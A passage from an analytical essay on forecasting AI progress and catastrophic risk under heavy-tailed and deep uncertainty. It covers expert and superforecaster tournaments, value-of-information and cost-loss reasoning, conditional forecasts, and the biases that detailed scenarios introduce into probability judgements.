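Explosive growth from AI would break the assumption more completely. Extreme value theory applied to American growth since 1945 could estimate how deep a recession or how strong a boom to expect in an economy where people do nearly all the thinking. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth is 15% because people no longer do nearly all the thinking.

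### Taleb's case against single-number forecasts

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, argues that forecasters should never give single numbers for heavy-tailed quantities. He and his colleagues made this argument in an exchange in the *International Journal of Forecasting* during the first months of COVID-19. Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo had earlier estimated the tail exponent of deaths from 72 historical epidemics to be below 1.

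Taleb and colleagues base part of their case on how slowly sample averages become reliable when a distribution has heavy tails. With 30 observations from a normal distribution, the sample average is a fairly reliable estimate of the true mean. For a heavy-tailed distribution with an exponent of about 1.13, they calculate that the same reliability requires 10¹⁴ observations. As a cautious rule, they treat any quantity with an exponent of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice. Even a correct mean may be far from typical outcomes. In one of their examples, a very spread-out lognormal distribution, 85% of outcomes fall below the mean, and half fall below 13% of it.

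They also object to forecasting yes-or-no questions, such as whether an epidemic will kill more than a million people. The probability can't exceed 100%, but the death toll can be many times the threshold. With an exponent of 3, the average outcome above a threshold is 1.5 times the threshold. With an exponent of 1.13 it is almost 9 times, and with an exponent of 1 or less it is infinite. Someone could answer such questions well for years and still be unprepared for the size of a disaster.

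Their point about exponential growth applies directly to AI. If a quantity grows as e^(rt), and the growth rate r itself follows an exponential distribution with mean m, the chance that the quantity has multiplied by more than x after time t is:

P(growth factor > x) = x^(−1/(mt))

The tail exponent is 1/(mt), where m is the mean growth rate and t is the number of years ahead, so it falls as t increases. With a mean growth rate of 10% a year, it is 2 after five years and 1 after ten. At an exponent of 1, the distribution of outcomes has an infinite mean, even though the distribution of growth rates is fairly ordinary. METR's time horizons also grow exponentially. Over three years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies them by about 35, and a 3.6-month doubling time by about 1,000. A forecast of when AI will reach a fixed threshold is much less sensitive to the doubling time than a forecast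 of how capable AI will be on a fixed date.

The main reply came from Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. They agree that the forecasts were bad, but answer that serious modellers never summarise a skewed distribution with one number and instead use the whole distribution, which can have heavy tails if the evidence supports them. This is a fair answer to the claim about single numbers, but it does less to show that the distributions were good. One of their own examples of failure is a forecast range of 3,100 to 65,000 swine flu deaths in the United Kingdom, where 457 people died.

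Ioannidis and colleagues also argue that the 72 epidemics are a badly biased sample, because historical records include the worst outbreaks and omit the rest, perhaps tens of millions with only a couple of deaths each. The earliest epidemic from sub-Saharan Africa in the data is HIV/AIDS, dated to 1920. In the published version of their reply, they add that most of the 72 were local epidemics, which makes it hard to know which past events to compare a new disease with.

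This criticism mainly affects the estimated chance that a new outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Adding millions of small outbreaks to the data would greatly lower that estimate, but it would not change how deaths are distributed among outbreaks that have already passed a high threshold, provided the records of those are reasonably complete. Cirillo and Taleb's result could therefore describe the death tolls of very large epidemics fairly well but still be a poor guide to how often a new disease causes one.

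The two sides disagree most about what to do. When a risk is heavy-tailed and could spread through a whole system, Taleb and colleagues want early precautions without waiting for better data. Ioannidis and colleagues accept this for the early days of an outbreak, but they expect data to narrow the range soon afterwards and note that precautions can also do serious harm. They ask whether society should prepare for an event with a chance of 0.1%, or 0.001%, or one in a hundred trillion. Their confidence that the data had already narrowed the range looks premature in hindsight. COVID-19 had killed about 450,000 people when they wrote, and reported deaths later passed seven million.

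### Whether good forecasters are good at rare events

Taleb and colleagues called forecasting tournaments a "masquerade" when people use them to assess tail risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments never had that purpose. Tetlock and Mellers helped run the research that identified superforecasters, for a US intelligence agency that wanted better answers to questions it could check soon. The organisers chose questions they judged to have a 10% to 90% chance of resolving yes. Nobody had tested whether superforecasters also did well on much rarer events. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but they do not know how quickly.

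Illustrative figures based on tournament results show the trade-off between catching threats and avoiding false alarms. To catch half of real threats, superforecasters would raise a false alarm in 16% of cases without a threat, and ordinary forecasters in 31%. To catch 99%, the rates would be 90% and 96%, so the superforecasters' advantage shrinks from 15 percentage points to 6.

False alarms are a bigger problem when the outcome is rare. Suppose one case in a thousand is a real threat, and superforecasters still catch half of real threats with a 16% false-alarm rate. In 1,000 cases, they would raise about 160 false alarms and have an even chance of catching the single real threat, or about 320 false alarms for each threat caught. If the precaution is inexpensive and the disaster large enough, it may still be worth taking every time, but the forecast would then contribute little to that decision.

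Tetlock and colleagues make a good case against giving up on tail probabilities altogether. Many technologies, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, have worst-case stories, and nobody has the resources to guard fully against all of them. Acting on some stories and dismissing others requires judging some to be more likely, even if nobody writes down a number. Taleb and colleagues make such judgements themselves when they concede that some risk claims are frivolous.

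### Deep uncertainty

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes used the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model describes how the system works, what probability distributions to give the model's main inputs, or how to value the possible outcomes. They wanted ways to make decisions without settling these questions first.

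By this definition, deep uncertainty differs from a wide range of possible outcomes. A forecaster may be very unsure of next year's oil price and still have a model and a record of errors that most colleagues accept. Uncertainty about the economic effects of advanced AI comes much closer to the definition. The choice between Acemoglu's model and the models of accelerating growth that Trammell and Korinek reviewed matters far more than refining the inputs of any one model.

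Sarma and colleagues treat forecasts of AGI as a case of deep uncertainty. Different definitions of AGI explain some of the disagreement, but the researchers find that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. More of the same data is unlikely to make them agree.

People can still state probabilities under deep uncertainty, and if the argument about worst-case stories is right, they can hardly avoid having some. A single probability will then mostly reflect whose model the forecaster trusts, so it helps to see the separate estimates before anyone pools them.

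### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to collect such estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and specialists went through four stages of forecasting and discussing threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, with some forecasts extending to 2100. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

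The widest disagreement was about AI. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given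 the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

The four AI results are only weak evidence that the specialists are also right about extinction. If the results were independent, the specialists' probabilities would have made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' did. But all four depended on AI improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and on any single question the specialists' probability was only about two to four times as high. The results also bear only on how soon powerful AI arrives, and provide almost no evidence about whether it would kill everyone, which is the other half of the disagreement.

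Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. A rule that always predicts "no change" does well on such questions until something rare occurs, so its success offers little reassurance about tail events.

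The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and views on long-run risk were close to zero, so a reader can't settle the dispute by trusting whoever has the best record. Most of the remaining questions will stay open for years, and the next group is due to be resolved in 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find questions, answerable by 2030, that would do most to change their minds. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The simple average of these estimates is about 10%, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. When estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, the choice of average can affect the combined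 forecast as much as any participant's beliefs do.

### Asking for very small probabilities

The answers may also depend on how well people handle small numbers. Someone who thinks in whole percentages won't give an answer between 0% and 1%, although that range includes both 1 in 200 and 1 in 2 million. Mistakes near zero are also lopsided, because an estimate can be far too high but can't be below zero. If 99 people answer 0.01% and one person types 10% by accident, the mean is 0.11%, eleven times what nearly everyone believes. The median stays at 0.01%, but it would also stay there if that person had meant 10% and had a good reason.

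The Forecasting Research Institute has made finding better ways to ask for low-probability forecasts a research priority. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a response to that plan, suggests asking for chances in the form "1 in x", having people compare one risk with another, and giving less weight to forecasters who handle small probabilities badly. Comparisons seem promising, because a person who can't tell 0.01% from 0.001% may still know that one disaster is less likely than another whose frequency is on record. Better questions can remove slips and inconsistencies, but they can't show that the remaining answers are right. Tetlock and colleagues summarise opponents of the whole effort as arguing that it might take centuries to learn which forecasters are well calibrated on events this rare.

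## What each kind of forecast is worth to a decision

Forecasters tend to call a fact informative if it removes a lot of uncertainty, but a fact is useful to a planner only if it could change the plan. The same facts can therefore rank very differently by these two standards.

### How much uncertainty a fact removes

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a set of possible outcomes with probabilities pᵢ, it is:

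H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has none. The economists in the growth survey gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance, so the question of whether it will happen has an entropy of 0.58 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another, on average. For an outcome Y and a set of scenarios s:

I = H(Y) − Σ pₛ × H(Y | s)

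If everything follows bell curves, this depends only on R, the share of the variance that lies between scenarios:

I = −½ × log₂(1 − R)

R was about 5% for the economists' growth forecasts, which gives 0.04 bits. By this measure, learning whether AI progress will be rapid barely reduces an economist's uncertainty about growth in 2030.

The formula is only a rough guide because it ignores differences in spread between scenarios. The economists were much less sure about growth if AI progress is rapid, and giving each case its own bell curve raises the figure to about 0.06 bits. The formula also fails badly when scenarios are far apart. It gives the invented forecaster with 94% of the variance between scenarios a gain of 2 bits, but the answer to a yes-or-no question can provide at most 1.

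### A precaution that costs a tenth of the loss

Suppose a planner can buy a precaution for 0.1L that fully prevents a loss of L. The loss happens only in a bad state of the world, which has a 14% chance. (The number comes from the economists' forecast of rapid AI progress, though rapid progress need not be bad.)

| | Bad state (14%) | Good state (86%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the precaution | L | 0 | 0.14L |
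| Buy the precaution | 0.1L | 0.1L | 0.1L |
| Learn the state, then choose | 0.1L | 0 | 0.014L |

A planner who looks only at the central case expects the good state and skips the precaution. A planner who weighs the 14% chance of the bad state buys the precaution and is better off by 0.04L on average. Knowing the state in advance would save a further 0.086L on average, because the planner would then buy the precaution only when it was needed. This further saving, called the value of information, is the most the planner should pay for a perfect forecast.

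Weather forecasters call this a cost-loss problem. *Cost/loss model and the relative value*, from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, explains that someone who knows only the long-run frequency p should choose whichever is cheaper, always paying the cost C of the precaution or always risking the loss L, which averages pL. A precaution that prevents the whole loss is therefore worth buying whenever p is greater than C/L. For our planner that threshold is 10%, so the superforecasters' 12.6%, the economists' 14% and the public's 18.1% all lead to the same choice. The planner also needs to know how well the precaution works. If it prevented only half the loss, then at the economists' 14% it would save 0.07L on average and cost 0.1L, so it would not be worth buying.

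Real forecasts are imperfect. Take the invented 2027 event from the discussion of scenario probabilities, which would raise the 14% to 42% if it happened and lower it to 7% if it didn't. The event provides about 0.10 bits about which state is coming, a sixth of the total. Its value depends on the price of the precaution:

| Cost of precaution | Best choice with no warning | Value of knowing the state | Value of waiting for the 2027 event |
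|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05L | Buy | 0.043L | 0 |
| 0.10L | Buy | 0.086L | 0.024L |
| 0.20L | Skip | 0.112L | 0.044L |
| 0.50L | Skip | 0.070L | 0 |

All four planners learn the same amount from the event, but the information is worthless to two of them because it doesn't change their decisions. A planner who can buy the precaution for 0.05L should do so even at a 7% risk, and one who must pay 0.50L should skip it even at a 42% risk. This is why, in writing about weather forecasts, Roulston (2002) separates a forecast's general quality from its benefit to a particular user, which depends on that user's options and on how much each outcome matters to them.

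ECMWF, a European forecasting centre, compared an ensemble of many forecasts, which gives probabilities, with a single high-resolution forecast. The ensemble was worth more to users at every ratio of the cost of protecting against bad weather to the loss it would cause. But weather users can work out from past performance when to act on a forecast. CAWCR, an Australian research centre, warns that they gain less if conditions change or the sample of past forecasts is too small, and anyone planning for advanced AI has both problems.

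### When a baseline is enough

Sometimes a planner can safely ignore everything except the central figure. Suppose the planner chooses a number a, the outcome turns out to be Y, and the loss is the square of the difference. If Y has mean μ, the expected loss is:

E[(a − Y)²] = (a − μ)² + Var(Y)

The planner can't do anything about the variance, so the best choice is a = μ, however wide the distribution. Economists call this certainty equivalence, because the planner acts as if the mean were certain to occur.

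Herbert Simon and Henri Theil extended the result to plans that unfold over several periods. Theil's *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957) showed that, under certain conditions, the best first step is the same as if every unknown were equal to its mean. Hansen and Sargent's *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"* (2004) gives the conditions as a quadratic objective, linear equations for how the world changes, and random shocks that follow a bell curve. Under these conditions, uncertainty still makes the planner worse off but doesn't change what the planner should do.

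A finance ministry that sets spending to match revenue might come close to meeting these conditions, if small surpluses and deficits are equally unwelcome and large ones are disproportionately bad. Even then, it needs the mean, and most published AI forecasts give medians. In the invented growth distribution at the start, the mean was 3.35%, the median 3% and the mode 2%. The median is the best choice when the loss is proportional to the size of the error. If guessing too low is nine times as bad per percentage point as guessing too high, the best choice is the 90th percentile, which was 5% in that distribution.

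Many decisions about AI involve lopsided losses like these. A government with too few people able to test dangerous models could suffer far more than one with too many. Many also involve thresholds. A model that is almost able to help someone make a pathogen may do little harm, while a slightly more capable one could do a great deal. The expected harm from a model of average ability can therefore be much smaller than the average harm across the range of possible models.

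Some actions are also irreversible. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't get them back. A delay can be irreversible too. In the table above, waiting for the 2027 event is worth 0.024L if the precaution still costs 0.1L afterwards. If the cost would rise above 0.22L by then, the planner should take the precaution now.

The mean can be a particularly bad guide when there is a small chance of a very large outcome. *Certainty equivalence*, a set of notes on the subject, gives an example in which the outcome averages zero but is slightly negative almost all the time and very large on rare occasions. If the chance of the large outcome is 5%, the two possible values are −1 and 19. With the cost function used in the notes, the best action has an expected cost of 1, while the action chosen for the mean has an expected cost of 2.8. The ratio between the two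 costs approaches 3 as the large outcome becomes rarer.

### Choosing questions by what they would reveal

If a forecast's value depends on what else could happen, planners need to know which events to watch for. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of forecasting questions that give early signs of which scenario is emerging. A group that includes Tetlock has tested one way to find such questions.

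For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. These events became the branching points of a "conditional tree", which usually had one for each of three dates. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened and if it didn't.

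The "value of information" measure used by McCaslin and colleagues is the mutual information between the event and extinction, as a percentage of the entropy of the extinction question. It does not include actions, costs or losses. Using a percentage allows comparison between people who start from very different estimates. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million has little uncertainty to remove, and must think there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning something that would raise the estimate to 0.1%.

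Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The difference was similar for later questions but not statistically significant. The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. Its answer would remove 6.3% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Another question, which would remove 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems in some country would do something like freeze the assets of 1% of the population for over a year.

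The ninefold advantage is tentative because it rests on eight people, who made some of their forecasts in under a minute. The comparison also favours the interviews, since interviewees could win $1,000 for a question that was informative about extinction, while people on the platforms had picked questions for their own reasons. Even so, the exercise shows how hard it is to find a good early sign. The interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, and an event that almost certainly won't happen is a poor early sign, however much it would change someone's mind.

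A tree can also help people find where they disagree. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests using the structure of another forecaster's tree with one's own probabilities.

### Forecasts that assume a test result

Companies and governments pay for tests of AI systems partly to learn when to act, so they would benefit from knowing in advance which results would change people's minds. In 2025 METR ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what they would conclude from several hypothetical results.

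The survey's main question was whether AI progress, measured by "effective compute", would become three times as fast. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The answer would be yes if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

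Both groups then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. METR concludes that this result would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. Both groups would have learned little from a high score on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, because many of them already expected one by 2027.

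Suppose a threefold acceleration were the bad state in the earlier example, with a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. Superforecasters would skip it at 8% and buy it at 18%, so the month-long test could change their decision. The experts would already have bought it at 20%, and a positive result would give them no reason to do anything different. (METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic, about twice the historical rate, is still short of the pilot's threshold, which also requires the faster pace to last for two years.)

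The groups disagreed much more about what acceleration would do to the world. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of global energy use in a single year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained, partly because the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. The medians could easily change in a larger survey, because the pilot had so few participants and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

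*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later study by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial. It surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and some with AI models from mid-2025 as well. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so AI had made no detectable difference.

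The surprise had only a small effect on forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Among those who answered again, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 did not change their answer. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would rise to 0.7%. A change from 0.3% to 0.7% makes no difference to most planners, because it affects only decisions about precautions that cost between 0.3% and 0.7% of the loss they would prevent. But when the loss is a pandemic, that range could include some very large programmes.

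### What a condition predicts and what an action causes

A conditional forecast describes what tends to happen together, but it doesn't necessarily show what would happen if someone brought the condition about. McCaslin and colleagues note that the links in their trees can be causal but don't have to be, and they did not ask interviewees which ones were causal.

Consider a law that halves the chance of an AI catastrophe. Governments are more likely to pass it after an alarming incident, when the danger is already greater:

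| | Chance that the law passes | Chance of catastrophe with the law | Chance of catastrophe without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming incident (20% likely) | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| No incident (80% likely) | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

A forecaster who believes all this should put the chance of catastrophe at 3.5% if the law passes and 1.5% if it doesn't. Both forecasts are correct, but someone who took the difference as the law's effect would conclude that the law more than doubles the risk. The law looks harmful because its passage is a sign that an incident has happened.

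Comparing forecasts within each row of the table removes the problem. This means asking forecasters to assume both the government's decision and the situation in which it would be made. Another solution is to ask them to imagine that the government decides by lottery, so that its choice is not evidence about the state of the world.

The bias can also make a policy look better than it is. Kokotajlo recommends Plan A, the agreement between the United States and China, mostly because he expects much less danger under it than under current conditions. But two governments willing to sign and verify such a deal would probably handle AI more carefully even without one. Some of the difference between his two forecasts may therefore come from the conditions that make the deal possible rather than from the deal itself.

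Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts partly because a 20% chance of some event does not show whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend asking how AI timelines would differ under various investment or diplomatic policies. A government needs such forecasts to choose a policy, but they are useful only if the question separates the policy's effects from the reasons a government might adopt it. Someone deciding whether to buy a precaution that is known to work does not need that separation, because a warning sign is useful to them even if it does not help cause the danger.

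### Choosing without probabilities

Some methods use scenarios to choose an action without saying how likely each one is. They are meant for deep uncertainty.

Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes helped develop at RAND, starts from a proposed plan. Analysts use a computer model to test the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions under which it fails, revise it and test it again. At the end, they can use probabilities to judge whether the remaining failures are likely enough to matter. In the earlier example, they would report that buying the precaution is better if the bad state has more than a 10% chance. Someone who thinks the chance is 12% can then agree with someone who thinks it is 60% that the precaution is worth buying.

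Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities. An action's regret in a given scenario is its cost minus the cost of the best action for that scenario. The planner finds each action's largest regret across the scenarios and picks the action for which it is smallest. Skipping the precaution has a largest regret of 0.9L, because the planner could have paid 0.1L instead of losing L. Buying it has a largest regret of 0.1L, so the planner buys it.

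The same planner would buy if the bad state had a one-in-a-million chance. With two scenarios and this kind of precaution, minimax regret always gives the same answer as assuming that each scenario has a 50% chance. The result can also depend on which scenarios someone thought to include. Suppose a third one has the precaution backfiring, perhaps because a hastily written rule stops people from using AI to defend against attacks, and causing damage of L:

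| Regret | Bad state | Good state | Precaution backfires | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0 | 0.1L | 1.1L | 1.1L |
| Skip | 0.9L | 0 | 0 | 0.9L |

A planner using minimax regret would now skip the purchase, even if nobody thinks a backfire is likely. If the bad state had a 14% chance, a planner who uses probabilities would still buy as long as the chance of a backfire were below 4%.

Economists who study robustness avoid some of this by limiting how bad the worst case can be. In Hansen and Sargent's version, the decision-maker starts with one main model, considers only models close to it, and chooses the action that does best if the worst of them is true. The solution resembles certainty equivalence, with a deliberately pessimistic forecast in place of the mean, but unlike in ordinary certainty equivalence, the amount of randomness affects the decision. Hansen and Sargent point out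 that the decision-maker behaves just like someone who believes the pessimistic model. The decision-maker hasn't stated a probability for each model, but choosing how far from the main model to look has a similar effect.

### RAND's advice and the problem of ranking precautions

Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners use AI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as single estimates to optimise around. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan or an attack like the one on September 11, 2001. Defence planners prepare for such events because they are plausible and serious, without waiting for consensus on their probability.

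In practice, this means deciding in advance what would prompt a change of plan. For example, if AI could independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or had largely automated more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off. But Sarma and colleagues warn against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People also disagree about what a milestone means once AI reaches it.

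The timing of the response should depend on the danger. Security measures should be based on what a model has been shown to do, and they should be in place before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can start once there are signs of displacement, but only if the government has already built the retraining programmes and set aside the money, which takes years.

Sarma and colleagues also discuss the common argument that preparing too little for early AGI is worse than preparing too much. They point out that premature rules can entrench large companies and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost, and that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending. They therefore favour actions that are useful in many scenarios, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. This is good advice where such actions exist and are cheap.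 But they acknowledge that many of these preparations would not be ready in time if AGI came within a few years, so their value also depends on the timeline.

Planners also have to choose among precautions that each help in only some scenarios. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, argues for scenario planning because neither experts nor forecasters have predicted AI reliably. But it grants that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone must decide which scenarios are more likely. Even the word "plausible" in RAND's advice rules out some scenarios as too improbable.

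Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally expensive precautions. The first prevents a loss of L that has a 14% chance of happening, and the second prevents a loss of 5L that has a 2% chance. From scenarios alone, the government could learn that the second loss is five times as large. With the probabilities, it could also calculate that the first precaution saves 0.14L on average and the second 0.10L. If the larger loss had a 3% chance, the second precaution would save 0.15L and be the better choice.

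## How detailed scenarios affect judgements of likelihood

The government in the last example would switch precautions if its estimate of the larger loss rose from 2% to 3%. Psychologists have found that the wording of a question can change people's estimates by a larger factor. In particular, adding details to a story can make it seem more likely, although each detail makes it less probable.

### The conjunction fallacy

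In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul to estimate the chances of several events in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. As *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports, one group estimated how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely. Another group estimated how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, though it should have been lower, because every future with both events also includes the suspension.

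The forecasters also judged how likely a fall in oil consumption was, and 245 Canadian students judged how likely a flood was. Each person saw only one version of a question, and the figures are geometric means.

| Outcome alone | Estimate | Outcome with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
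| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the oil result was weaker because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise. In other experiments, they found that naming a motive made a crime seem more likely if the motive was believable but not obvious. A scenario should therefore influence readers most when it supplies a cause they wouldn't have thought of. For many people, a story about AI speeding up its own development does this.

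No forecaster in Istanbul compared the two versions, so none contradicted themselves. People do contradict themselves when they compare such versions directly, an error that Tversky and Kahneman call the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had campaigned for social justice, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. In a similar test with symptoms, an average of 91% of practising physicians ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone.

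The second group of forecasters may have learned something from the scenario. Perhaps an invasion of Poland was the most plausible cause of a diplomatic break, and the first group hadn't thought of it. In that case, the first group's 0.14% was too low, and the scenario moved the second group in the right direction. The experiment can't rule this out, because it shows only that the two averages are inconsistent. Neither event happened in 1983, but that is almost no evidence of whether estimates below 1% were accurate. This explanation doesn't work for the Linda problem, though, because the students saw both descriptions.

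The wording of a question can prevent much of the error. In one problem, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. With this wording, 65% gave the second group a higher figure than the first, which is impossible. The share fell to 31% when students first estimated how many men were over 55, and to 25% when they estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages. With both changes it was 11%. Someone asking about an AI scenario could likewise ask in how many of 100 possible futures AI automates most research by 2030, and in how many of the same 100 it does so and unemployment also passes 10%.

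Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make these errors in ordinary forecasting. They think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. It is easy to describe how a careful plan would succeed, because each step is likely. The plan may be just as likely to fail, but it could fail in many different ways, each of which seems improbable.

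### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is:

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

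"Unpacking" a description means listing the specific possibilities it contains, which generally increases its support even though the event stays the same. Suppose someone's support for "AI causes a financial crisis by 2035" is 2, and their support for the alternative is 8. The judged probability of a crisis is its share of the total support, which is 2/10, or 20%. If naming three ways a crisis could start raises its support to 3, the probability becomes 3/11, or 27%. If the person instead hears about several ways regulators could prevent a crisis, and support for the alternative rises to 12, the probability falls to 2/14, or 14%.

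Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. They described a young woman with abdominal pain and asked half of the physicians for the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. All of them knew that she had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%. Physicians with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%. Those with the long list gave the three added conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69%, and gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% on the short list.

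That could be a failure of memory, if the longer list reminded some physicians of diagnoses they had overlooked. A second experiment excluded this explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each judged one of four outcomes:

- he dies in hospital (14%)
- he leaves hospital but dies within a year (26%)
- he lives for between one and ten years (55%)
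- he lives for more than ten years (69%).

The averages add up to 164%. Physicians already know that a patient might live for five years, so the excess must come from attention to whichever outcome they were asked about. Only about 13 physicians judged each outcome, but even the low end of the total's 95% confidence interval (134% to 194%) is far above 100%. All four groups also gave higher figures than the rates in the medical literature, so their judgements were inaccurate as well as inconsistent.

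When there are only two possibilities, the inflation seems to disappear. One group of medical students put the same man's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78%, and another group put his chance of dying there at 21%. Support theory predicts that such pairs add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues dispute this prediction in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, because their own experiments produced totals both above and below 100%.

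Unpacking can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students a case of fever and headache. 20% of the students would have ordered a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, compared with 32% when it also named four more serious conditions.

This matters for surveys like the one by Karger and colleagues, in which economists divided 100% among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Their division can still depend on how finely the survey splits each possibility, as it did for the woman with abdominal pain. If the survey had described three kinds of rapid progress, support theory predicts that their combined probability would have been higher than 14%. Two of the British government's five scenarios involve relatively slow progress and only one involves AI that outperforms experts, so anyone who assigned probabilities to the five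 might give too little to that one.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock tested the effect of scenarios on political experts during the nearly twenty years of forecasting research behind his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divided experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many small ideas and doubt grand theories. Foxes usually forecast more accurately.

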